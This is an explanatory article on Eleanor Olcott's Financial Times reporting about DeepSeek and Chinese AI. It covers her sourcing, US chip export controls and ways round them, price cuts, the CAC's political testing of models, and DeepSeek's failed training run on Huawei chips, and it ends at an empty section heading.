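# Eleanor Olcott's Financial Times reporting on DeepSeek and Chinese AI

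## Who Eleanor Olcott is and how her stories are sourced

Eleanor Olcott is the Financial Times's China technology correspondent, based in Beijing. Since 2023, much of her reporting has covered how Chinese AI companies get chips, cut costs and train models under US export controls, which limit the advanced chips that can go to China. Her main subjects include DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

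People who argue about Chinese AI cite these stories because they have few other sources. Chinese developers publish technical papers on a model's design and test scores, but they seldom disclose who sold them their chips, what officials asked of them, or which training attempts failed. The stories also support opposing views on whether US chip export controls work. In August 2025, the FT reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips. The news site Semafor, in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), presented the episode as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors, which helps the case that the controls work. Three weeks earlier, the FT had reported on Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which people can cite as evidence that the controls are being evaded.

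Olcott studied at the University of Cambridge and at Schwarzman College, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and worked as a China policy analyst at the research firm TS Lombard, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Eleanor Olcott*. The business school CKGSB adds that the TS Lombard job was in London and that she worked in Hong Kong and Taiwan before Beijing. Engelsberg Ideas' *Eleanor Olcott*, an earlier profile from her time as a journalist in Taiwan, says that she studied Chinese politics at Cambridge, also has a degree from National Taiwan University, and speaks Mandarin. Her first story about DeepSeek dates from the summer of 2024, about half a year before R1, according to the notes to an FT podcast, *The story behind DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025).

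Olcott was a finalist for the 2025 Young Journalist award from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which gives annual journalism awards. Qianer Liu of the technology publication The Information won, and John Yoon of the New York Times was the other finalist, according to SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2025). SOPA also posted Olcott's entry, which is a more useful sample of how she works than any profile. It contains five FT articles from August to November 2024, with their bylines, credits and later notes. Only two are about AI. The others cover the slump in Chinese venture capital, a half-built PwC campus on the island of Hainan, and the factories that sew clothes for Shein.

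### Training, inference and the US controls

Her AI stories often depend on the difference between training and inference. The FT's definitions appear in an extract in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. In training, a model learns from a large dataset. During inference, the trained model makes a prediction or produces a response, such as a chatbot's answer.

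The two make very different demands on hardware. To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next token (a piece of a word) in a long run of text. Software measures the error, works out how much each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed, and shifts each one slightly. This cycle repeats for weeks. One chip would take far too long, so thousands share the work and keep exchanging results. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of the chips. Reliability matters too, since one faulty chip or a bug in the supporting software can halt the entire run.

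Weaker chips are less of a handicap for inference than for training. The parameters no longer change, and a single server or a small group of them can answer a query. A company with weaker chips can buy more of them and accept a higher electricity bill. Good chips still help a great deal because they lower the cost of each answer, and a company with millions of users may use more computation to answer them than it used for training.

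The US Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It required a licence to sell China any chip above set levels of both computing power and communication speed, which in practice stopped exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower communication. In October 2023 the department dropped the communication speed test and judged chips by their total computing power and their computing power relative to size. The new rules also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less computing power than the H100 but fast memory, so it is decent for inference but poor for training.

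The Trump administration restricted the H20 too, in April 2025, but reversed the decision that summer. In August, Semafor noted, Beijing itself warned Chinese AI firms against buying the H20, citing security and quality. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The decision pleased Nvidia, but Democrats and China hardliners condemned it, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Washington approved the sales in January 2026, and Beijing then restricted Chinese companies from buying. By early March Nvidia had stopped making its chips for the Chinese market, according to an FT story cited in Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). The B200, which is more powerful than the H200, has remained off limits.

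These dates affect how to read any one story. Nvidia could ship an H20 to China freely in March 2025, could not in May, and could again (with a licence) by late summer. A report of Chinese companies using "restricted" chips may describe smuggling or a stockpile bought legally a year earlier. The companies may also be renting the chips. Olcott (2024) pointed out in one of the SOPA articles that no rule at that time stopped Chinese-owned companies in the United States from using top-end chips in American data centres.

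### How a story is built

That article, from November 2024, is about Chinese technology groups hiring AI staff in California, and its sourcing is typical of her company reporting. Olcott attributes each claim separately and gives the number of sources. Three people familiar with the matter described Alibaba's approaches to engineers from OpenAI and other US companies. Two described an email from an Alibaba recruiter. One gave the name and purpose of a new AI team at Meituan, the food delivery company. She also uses material that was public at the time, including Alibaba's job advertisements on LinkedIn and the LinkedIn profile of a co-founder of the start-up Moonshot. She credits the Chinese site 36Kr with first reporting who was running Meituan's AI unit. Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance and Moonshot did not respond to her, and she notes this at the relevant point for each company.

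The other four pieces use different mixes of sources. Her October 2024 story on cheap Chinese models relies largely on a named source, Lee Kai-Fu, who runs the start-up 01.ai and supplied the figure for its spending on pre-training a model. For the venture capital article, which she wrote with Wang Xueqiao, the FT spoke to 11 executives at investment firms as well as academics and entrepreneurs. Most did not want to be named because, according to the article, they had no authority to speak for their investors. The reporters also visited a science park in Suzhou and found dusty, empty offices.

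The PwC story is the best supported of the five. A person close to the firm said that construction had stopped. Olcott visited the site and photographed the concrete shells, and workers there and on a neighbouring project told her the same. Three institutions that PwC had named as partners told the FT that they were no longer involved. The insider, the workers and the institutions are unlikely to have all relied on one mistaken source. Stories about AI chips can rarely be checked this way, because a reporter standing outside a Chinese data centre cannot see which processors are inside or whether a training run crashed.

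The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) sets a general rule of at least two sources for any story with contentious allegations. Only the editor of the day may approve an exception, and reporters must describe anonymous sources as precisely as they can without exposing them. In *Witness Statement of Lionel Barber* (2011), the paper's then editor had already told a public inquiry into the British press that every story should normally have two sources, whether on or off the record. An FT spokeswoman once told the trade magazine Press Gazette that reporters who use anonymous sources must put any criticism to the company concerned and print its answer, even if it is "no comment".

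Barber also said that the reporter is primarily responsible for a source's accuracy and integrity, and that a news editor asks questions where that seems necessary. The paper's editor does not routinely learn who the sources are, although Barber once killed a story about drone attacks in Pakistan because he doubted its sources. So one or two people at the FT usually check an anonymous source, and nobody outside the paper can repeat the check. This is also the paper's own account of its standards, which gives some reason for confidence in its stories but does not establish whether a particular one is right.

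### What a reader can check

Olcott's stories attribute their claims carefully, but readers can check less than the attributions might suggest. Lee's interview is on the record, so there is no real doubt that he gave the figure, but whether it is true depends on 01.ai's accounts. When sources are unnamed, readers have mainly the number of sources to go on, which is weaker evidence than it seems. "Three people familiar with the matter" could be an engineer, a supplier and an official who each saw the events, or three people at the same company who heard the same account. Readers also can't tell what motives the sources had, and the sources could include a rival's employee or an investor with money in another chip maker.

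Documents are better evidence, but readers can't always check them. For its July 2025 story on chip smuggling, the FT analysed dozens of sales contracts along with company filings, and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. Anyone can usually read a filing, but unless the paper prints the private contracts, readers have to trust that its reporters read them correctly and calculated the national total correctly from them. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* includes Nvidia's reply that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the FT's own statement that it had found no sign that Nvidia was involved or knew. The FT's statement narrows the accusation and is easily lost when the story is retold.

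Published data can also mislead. The venture capital article gave the number of start-ups founded in China as 51,302 in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, citing the data provider IT Juzi. The FT later added a note at the foot of the article explaining that the figures cover a selective group of start-ups connected with venture capital, and it changed the chart to make this clearer. In the copy that SOPA posted, the sentence in the body still gives the numbers without the qualification, so a reader who skips the note could think they cover all new Chinese companies.

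Later evidence can confirm or refute some claims that readers cannot check themselves. A company may release a delayed model and describe the hardware, or prosecutors may charge a smuggler and present invoices in court. But no evidence this firm ever emerges for most claims about what happened inside a Chinese laboratory.

### Who wrote what

Work described as "Olcott's reporting" is often joint. Olcott has the sole byline on three of the five SOPA articles. She shares the byline with Wang Xueqiao on the venture capital article, and with Stephen Foley and Chan Ho-him on the PwC article. Three of the five also end by crediting additional reporting to Cristina Criddle, Ryan McMorrow or Cheng Leng, including the story on cheap models, which carries only Olcott's byline.

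Olcott wrote her two most cited AI stories of 2025 with Zijing Wu. According to the Marketing Society's *Zijing Wu*, Wu is the FT's Hong Kong bureau chief and Asia technology correspondent, who covered deals for Bloomberg and then spent a decade investing in Chinese start-ups before returning to journalism. The technology site Ars Technica republished both stories with their bylines. Wu's name comes first on the 24 July smuggling story, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), and Olcott's comes first on the 14 August DeepSeek story, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). We can't tell from the byline order who found which source.

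Most people never see those bylines, because the FT charges for access and they read about its stories in other outlets. Mishra's (2025) Reuters version of the August story, *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*, credits only "the Financial Times". So do the two Semafor items and Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). An FT story about Chinese chips may well be Olcott's, but several of her colleagues cover the same subject, so the byline is needed to confirm who wrote it. Semafor's March 2026 item on Nvidia, for example, does not show that the story was hers.

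Details also change in these summaries. Wu and Olcott wrote that at least $1 billion of Nvidia processors reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls. Export Compliance Daily described the smuggling as happening "about a month after" the new restrictions. The difference is small, but it makes a three-month total sound more like a single burst.

Olcott also writes and speaks outside the news pages. The Shein article in her SOPA entry is a column, which the FT labels as opinion. She writes it in the first person, reports on the eight factories she visited, and ends with a forecast for industrial China that she would have had to attribute to someone else in a news story. She appears on FT podcasts, including Saragosa's *Tech in 2025* (2025), an episode from the week of the DeepSeek shock on whether China was catching up with the United States. She also posts on X. The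 FT asks its journalists in its code to frame their opinions reasonably there, but its two-source rule applies to stories.

The news stories contain some interpretation, usually in the first sentence. The smuggling story opens with $1 billion of chips and adds that the trade exposes the limits of Washington's efforts to hold China back. The DeepSeek story opens with a failed training run and adds that it highlights the limits of Beijing's push to replace US technology. The chip trade and the failed run are sourced factual claims, while the remarks about limits are the reporters' judgment of what those facts mean. The number of sources has no bearing on whether that judgment is right.

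## 2023 and 2024: getting round chip limits and cutting prices

In March 2023, five months after the US controls began, Olcott, Qianer Liu and Demetri Sevastopulo reported in the FT that Chinese companies under US sanctions were still getting high-end American chips. The companies were iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company, both of which Washington had blacklisted in 2019. Two iFlytek employees said it was renting access to Nvidia's A100, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Three senior employees said SenseTime had used intermediaries to buy banned components. A summary of the story, *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, adds that SenseTime bought hardware through subsidiaries that the US rules didn't cover, and that the company said it complied with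 international trade standards.

### Why renting escaped the rules

A sanctioned company can buy chips through a subsidiary, though whether this is legal depends on who the buyer is on paper and what the seller knows. It can also rent them by uploading its data and code to a cloud provider, training the model on the provider's chips and downloading the result. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company whose founders had worked at Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, or $1.25 per chip. An executive at a provider in Shenzhen said that many customers approached it through shell companies. A US company also offered A100s to Chinese clients over the cloud, and one of its employees said its lawyers believed the export controls did not limit this.

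The lawyers were probably right. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the October 2022 rules covered only the physical export, re-export or in-country transfer of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, regarded cloud computing as a service, and its export regulations did not cover services. BIS had some power over what "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) do to support restricted activities abroad, but that power depended on what they knew, and cloud providers did not have to find out where their customers were.

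The March 2023 story left open where the rented chips were. CSET, apparently discussing this story, noted that the reporting gave no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China. Chips inside China would have been either smuggled goods or stock from before October 2022, and a rule on foreign data centres would not have affected them. A provider in Singapore or Virginia could keep buying new chips and renting them to Chinese customers.

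In August 2024, Reuters provided better evidence for the foreign route. It read public tender documents and found several Chinese organisations seeking to rent restricted chips from US cloud companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips* (2024). Anyone can check the tenders, but they show only what the buyers wanted, not whether they got it.

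Two weeks later, Ryan McMorrow and Olcott reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (Low, 2024) reposted the opening of their article with its byline. Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. AI-Galaxy had charged $10 for the same number of chips 18 months earlier, so the Chinese price may have fallen by 40%. McMorrow and Olcott took the low prices as a sign of plentiful supply and evasion of the controls. Prices are indirect evidence of this, because they can also be low when demand is weak, and the A100 was a four-year-old design by then. But the reporters also described a black market in the chips, so their argument did not depend on prices alone.

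### How Washington responded

Washington took more than three years to restrict renting chips through cloud services. BIS told the FT in 2023 that it "vigorously investigates potential violations" but does not comment on specific allegations, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. In *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS set out several ways to license cloud services and preferred licensing by customer. It also warned that companies on a customer list would keep changing their names. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of users training AI models.

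Chinese companies kept renting chips abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, the FT later reported that the two companies were training their most advanced models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips leased from non-Chinese operators. Such renting was still generally legal at the end of July 2026. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that a bill to give BIS power over remote access had passed the House in January and was awaiting a Senate vote.

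BIS then acted without the bill. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units on the US government's measure of processing performance, or about 2,400 A100 chips, which score just under 5,000 each. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

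The rule also deals with some of the methods in the 2023 story. It applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so using a subsidiary elsewhere no longer gets round the limits. Overseas data centres must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) explains that exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. But BIS (2026) described the rule's target as arrangements "involving data centers in third countries", so it will probably do little about a provider in Shanghai that rents out chips already in China.

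### The price war

Chinese companies also tried to get by with less computing power. In October 2024, Olcott reported that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had cut their inference prices by more than 90% in a price war. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, which became famous three months later, and 01.ai were also cutting prices. Their methods included training on smaller datasets and hiring skilled engineers at low wages.

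Her main example was 01.ai's Yi-Lightning model, which cost 14 cents per million tokens, compared with $4.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yi-Lightning had just put 01.ai in joint third place with xAI, behind OpenAI and Google, in a ranking of AI companies based on users' votes. Lee Kai-Fu, 01.ai's founder, told her that the aim was to build a competitive model that was "five to 10 times less expensive" for developers, rather than the best one.

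The article also gave a price of 26 cents for a smaller OpenAI model, which it called "GPT o1-mini". This is almost certainly a mistake for GPT-4o mini, a different model. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens (the user's text) and output tokens (the answer), so a single price must be an average that assumes some mix of the two. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gives prices of 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output. With three input tokens for every output token, the average is (3 × 15 + 60) ÷ 4, or 26.25 cents. The same mix, applied to the August 2024 prices in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs* (2024), also gives the article's figure for GPT-4o.

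No mix of input and output prices gives 26 cents for o1-mini, which OpenAI (2024) had launched five weeks before the article. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *o1-mini*, lists input alone at $1.10. AnotherWrapper's *o1-mini Pricing* (2026), a less reliable third-party listing, lists input at $3.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average at 3:1 | Figure in the article |
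|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | Not named |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.38 | $4.40 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | $1.10 | $4.40 | $1.93 | $0.26 |
| o1-mini (AnotherWrapper) | $3.00 | $12.00 | $5.25 | $0.26 |

The correction matters because GPT-4o mini is the fairer comparison. It was OpenAI's cheap model for everyday use, and it had ranked third on the LMSYS leaderboard that August, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. It cost less than twice as much as Yi-Lightning, so the 31-fold gap came mostly from comparing a cheap Chinese model with an expensive American one. US prices were also falling, though no chip shortage was forcing them down. OpenAI had halved GPT-4o's input price in August and cut its output price by a third.

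The article uses "inference costs" to mean the price customers pay. A company in a price war may charge less than it spends to win or keep customers, so a 90% price cut doesn't show that the cost of answering a query fell by 90%. Some of the cut surely came from real savings, but the published prices can't show how much.

Lee's figure of $3 million for Yi-Lightning covers only the cost of pre-training. This is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from general text before developers fine-tune it for particular uses. A figure for one pre-training run would not normally include salaries, earlier experiments or failed runs. The article called it a small fraction of what OpenAI and others had cited for their large models, but gave none of their figures, so readers can't tell whether Lee and the other companies were counting the same things.

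### What the "experts" are

One of the main technical savings came from a design that Olcott's article calls "model-of-expert" and researchers call mixture of experts. The article describes it as combining many neural networks trained on industry-specific data. The usual design differs from what this description suggests, which is a model with separate experts in fields such as finance and medicine, each trained on its own data.

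A language model consists of a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In an ordinary "dense" model, each layer contains one large block of parameters that works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of those blocks with a set of smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small network called a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts do any computation. If the router picks experts 3 and 7 for a token x, the layer's output is

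y = g₃E₃(x) + g₇E₇(x)

where E₃(x) and E₇(x) are the two experts' results and g₃ and g₇ are weights that the router calculates from its scores. With 64 experts of equal size and two in use, each token needs only 1/32 of the expert computation that it would need if all 64 worked on it. The model still has the capacity of all 64, because different tokens go to different experts.

The developer normally trains the router and the experts together on the same general data, without assigning subjects to the experts. Any specialisation emerges during training and often follows features such as punctuation or word type more than industry. Researchers have also trained separate networks on different subjects and then merged them, which is closer to the article's description but is not what the term usually means.

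The article is right that the approach saves computation and that training can fail more easily. A router may start sending most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others with too little training data, so developers have to add a correction that spreads the load. The design also has drawbacks that matter under export controls. All the experts must stay in memory, even though most are unused for any one token. They usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer that uses experts. This makes slow links, like those Nvidia built into the H800, a bigger handicap.

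The misunderstanding also affects the article's claim that Chinese companies were competing to build high-quality datasets to train these "experts". They may well have been competing over data, and Lee described scanning books and collecting WeChat articles that are not on the open web. But good data helps dense models too, so this design did not cause the competition.

### Hiring in California

In November 2024, a month after Lee told her that China's large pool of cheap engineers gave it an advantage, Olcott reported that the country's biggest technology groups were looking for much more expensive engineers in Silicon Valley. Alibaba was recruiting in Sunnyvale for a team to work on Accio, its AI search engine for merchants, and a recruiter told candidates that the company planned to spin the team off as a start-up. Meituan's executives had become alarmed that they were behind on AI, and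 its new unit was exploring menu translation and AI companions. A former OpenAI researcher described being bombarded with messages from Chinese companies, which wanted both to hire and to learn about work at OpenAI.

ByteDance had the most established operation. One team worked on AI features for TikTok, and other researchers worked on the company's Doubao language model with colleagues in China and Singapore. They reported to Zhu Wenjia, who was mainly in Beijing. This is more significant than the recruiting emails because people in California were helping to build one of China's leading models.

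Olcott connects the hiring with chips, since Chinese-owned companies in the United States could use top-end processors in American data centres. CSET had similarly noted in 2023 that a Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for its own data centre in Virginia, because the chips never left the country. Olcott did not report that any of these teams was training models this way. It is unclear whether the November 2026 rule closes this route, because the licence applies to exporting or transferring chips, and a chip sold and used inside the United States isn't exported.

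Baidu had tried something similar. Its Silicon Valley research centre employed several hundred people at its peak in 2017, under well-known scientists such as Andrew Ng. Internal conflict and worsening US-China relations drove out senior staff, and Baidu sharply cut back the centre.

### Money for start-ups

Alibaba and ByteDance could pay for this from their existing businesses, but start-ups needed investors. In September 2024 Olcott and Wang Xueqiao described the collapse of the venture capital industry. One Beijing executive told them that "the whole industry has just died before our eyes".

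The most quoted evidence, IT Juzi's count of new start-ups, is the weakest. The count fell by 98% between 2018 and 2023, but it covers only companies that have received venture funding and some others in fields that investors follow. A company founded in 2023 may not raise money until 2025 and may not appear in the database until then, which would make the latest years look too low even in a healthy market. The number of new start-ups probably did fall, though, since fundraising had also dropped.

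In interviews, three executives separately estimated that state-run funds now supplied about 80% of the capital. Venture capital depends on a few big successes paying for many failures, but officials who manage public money do not want to explain losses. Two executives said state investors had asked for guaranteed returns of 6% to 8% a year. Many funding contracts oblige a start-up to buy back its shares if it fails to list by a set date, and funds had begun to enforce those terms. The state-owned Shenzhen Capital Group had filed 41 lawsuits since 2023, 35 of them against companies, most of which had missed such a deadline and not bought back their shares. Some funds made founders personally liable, and one investor said founders had to put their house and car "on the line".

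The investors named humanoid robots and electric flying vehicles as the fields gaining ground, and did not mention language models. But in January 2026 two Chinese model developers, Zhipu (which trades as Knowledge Atlas) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong. A listing lets early investors sell their shares, something the people in the article had lost hope of seeing. The executive who declared the whole industry dead was too gloomy, at least about AI. The listings are much weaker evidence about the fall in new companies, because Zhipu was founded in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021. Two companies in the most fashionable field could also succeed while the market stayed bad for everyone else.

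### The political test

The Chinese state also decides whether a company may offer its model to the public. Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu, not Olcott, wrote the FT's main story on this, published in July 2024. They reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was making companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.ai put their models through a review to ensure that they "embody core socialist values". *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a hostile commentary on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the story at length.

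Before the test, developers filter problematic material out of the training data and build a database of thousands of sensitive keywords and questions, on subjects like "inciting the subversion of state power". They are supposed to update the keywords every week. Officials then ask the model a long series of questions, many about Chinese politics and Xi Jinping, and examine the answers. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a CAC team tested its model in the company's conference room. The model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so the staff asked other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

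The easiest way to pass would be to refuse anything sensitive, and most Chinese chatbots did reject questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. To discourage this, guidance from February 2024 said that models should reject no more than 5% of a set of questions they are supposed to answer. A separate set contains questions they should refuse, so a user could not defeat the system by asking only difficult political questions, despite the blog author's joke that this would work. A model therefore has to distinguish between the two kinds, even when a harmless question about Chinese history or government resembles a forbidden one.

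The legal basis is measures in force since August 2023, which require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values. In November 2025 a national standard replaced the February 2024 guidance but kept the same basic method of filtered data, keyword lists and sets of test questions.

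## 2025 and 2026: DeepSeek's rise and its trouble with Huawei chips

DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Four days later, *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) profiled the company and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the FT. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by more than $600 billion, as investors feared AI companies might need far fewer chips than expected.

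### The hedge fund's chips

In 2015 Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with the help of AI and later set up DeepSeek. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, repeated the FT's main points for Fortune. Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, and people who knew him took it for an odd hobby. A business partner remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to build a cluster of 10,000 chips and whose only explanation was that it would be a game changer. The partner thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

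By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS credits the FT for this but names no article. The figure may not be Olcott's, since her colleague Ryan McMorrow had written about High-Flyer for the FT in June 2024. The purchases were legal because they predated the export controls. Only four other Chinese companies had that many chips, all of them large technology companies.

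DeepSeek was therefore an outsider to the AI industry, but it had enough money to pay its researchers about as well as ByteDance did. Liang said in a July 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. The traders' experience also helped, because high-frequency trading firms compete to make their computers a tiny fraction of a second faster, and DeepSeek's engineers needed similar skills to get the most from a limited number of chips.

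DeepSeek said it trained the model that made it famous on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, rather than on the older A100s. Its researchers used the A100s to run experiments and learn how to operate a large cluster.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known number about DeepSeek comes from its paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

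2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek disclosed, this comes to about 57 days. The dollar figure is what it would have cost to rent the machines for the final, successful run. Like most single-run figures, it leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, and it also excludes the cost of answering users' questions. CSIS lists fine-tuning among the omissions too, but DeepSeek's paper counts a little of it, about 5,000 GPU hours. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 in computing alone, according to DeepSeek's later account in Nature.

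DeepSeek explained these limits in the V3 paper, but other people compared the cost of one run with the entire budgets of American companies. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent a total of $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the run. It also estimated that they had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Both cost figures could be right, because one covers a single run and the other covers all the equipment.

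Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had used banned H100s. There is decent evidence that it used H800s, since many of V3's technical improvements compensate for slow links between chips, and a company with H100s would have had less reason to develop them. This doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in its data centres.

DeepSeek's achievement was real, even in the corrected story. CSIS points out that researchers at US universities had already reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. It also argues that costs fell in line with earlier trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had achieved this.

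### Distillation and Robin Li's complaints

On 29 January OpenAI told the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to reproduce the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, where they can also use the teacher's internal data, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. An outsider generally gets only the text, which is still very good training material. OpenAI's terms of service forbid rivals from using its models' output this way.

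If OpenAI was right, the $5.6 million also leaves out part of what OpenAI spent on the teacher model. Early versions of DeepSeek's models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. CSIS considers this quite strong evidence for OpenAI's claim, but it is weaker than CSIS suggests, because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022 and a model trained on web pages could have picked up the phrase there. DeepSeek said that V3's data came from web crawling and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Account records showing who had questioned OpenAI's models would be much better evidence. Anthropic made an accusation of that kind in February 2026, saying DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models.

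In April 2025, Olcott reported that Robin Li, the head of China's Baidu, had complained that DeepSeek's model handled only text, made things up too often, and was slow and expensive by Chinese standards. Li was not a neutral judge, since he was promoting Baidu's own models and Baidu had also added DeepSeek to its search engine. But his complaint about text still applied a year later, when DeepSeek's next major model, V4, couldn't handle images or video, according to Baptista, Wang and Pan (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek fixed this with V4.1-Flash in September 2026.

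### The failed training run

By August 2025 people had been waiting months for R2, the expected successor to R1. Olcott and Wu then reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Just after R1's release, Chinese authorities urged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles*. "Urged" could mean anything from a suggestion to an order. Officials were pressing other companies. In the week of the FT story, Reuters reported that the internet regulator, the CAC, had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to justify their purchases of Nvidia's H20.

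DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it trained R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office, but DeepSeek still did not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. People in the industry had expected R2 to launch in May, but the launch was delayed and rivals gained ground.

Retellings of the story differ on how well inference on Huawei's Ascend chips was going. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* describes DeepSeek as already relying on Ascend for inference. TrendForce says DeepSeek and Huawei were still trying to make R2 work on Ascend for inference. TrendForce's version is less flattering to Huawei, and it is consistent with R2 not having been released yet.

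The sources were unnamed, but the story is technically plausible. Industry sources told the FT that Chinese chips trailed Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips and software, all of which matter more for training than for inference.

### Why training suffers more

The first issue is stability. If a chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 2,048 chips will have a failure about once a day (50,000 ÷ 2,048 is about 24 hours). Each failure stops the training run, and engineers have to find the fault and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If this takes an hour, the cluster loses about 4% of its time. With chips that fail ten times as often, a fault comes every two and a half hours and the loss is nearly 30%. A larger cluster would lose more. When a chip fails during inference, one server drops out and another answers the question.

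Slow links between chips waste time at every training step, because the chips have to exchange results before starting the next step. If the computation takes one second and the exchange a tenth of a second, a step takes 1.1 seconds. With links ten times slower, it takes two seconds, and the chips spend half of that time waiting. Engineers can reduce the delay by running some of the computation and the exchange at the same time. The research group Epoch AI found that Nvidia's own links were over ten times faster than the standard connection on Huawei's Ascend 910C, although Huawei has since developed a faster connection.

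Software may have been the hardest problem for DeepSeek. Unlike inference, training keeps adjusting the model's parameters, and small errors in the adjustments can build up over weeks until the model stops improving. DeepSeek had also written some of V3's training code specifically for Nvidia's chips to get more speed out of them. Its engineers would have had to rewrite that code for Ascend with less mature debugging tools.

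Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the FT that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that it was only a matter of time before the company caught up. A week after the story, DeepSeek released V3.1, an update to V3, and said the model used a number format suited to the next generation of Chinese chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use the same format, so it was weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek would train on, though many people took it as a sign that DeepSeek was about to switch to Chinese chips.

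### Other reasons for the delay

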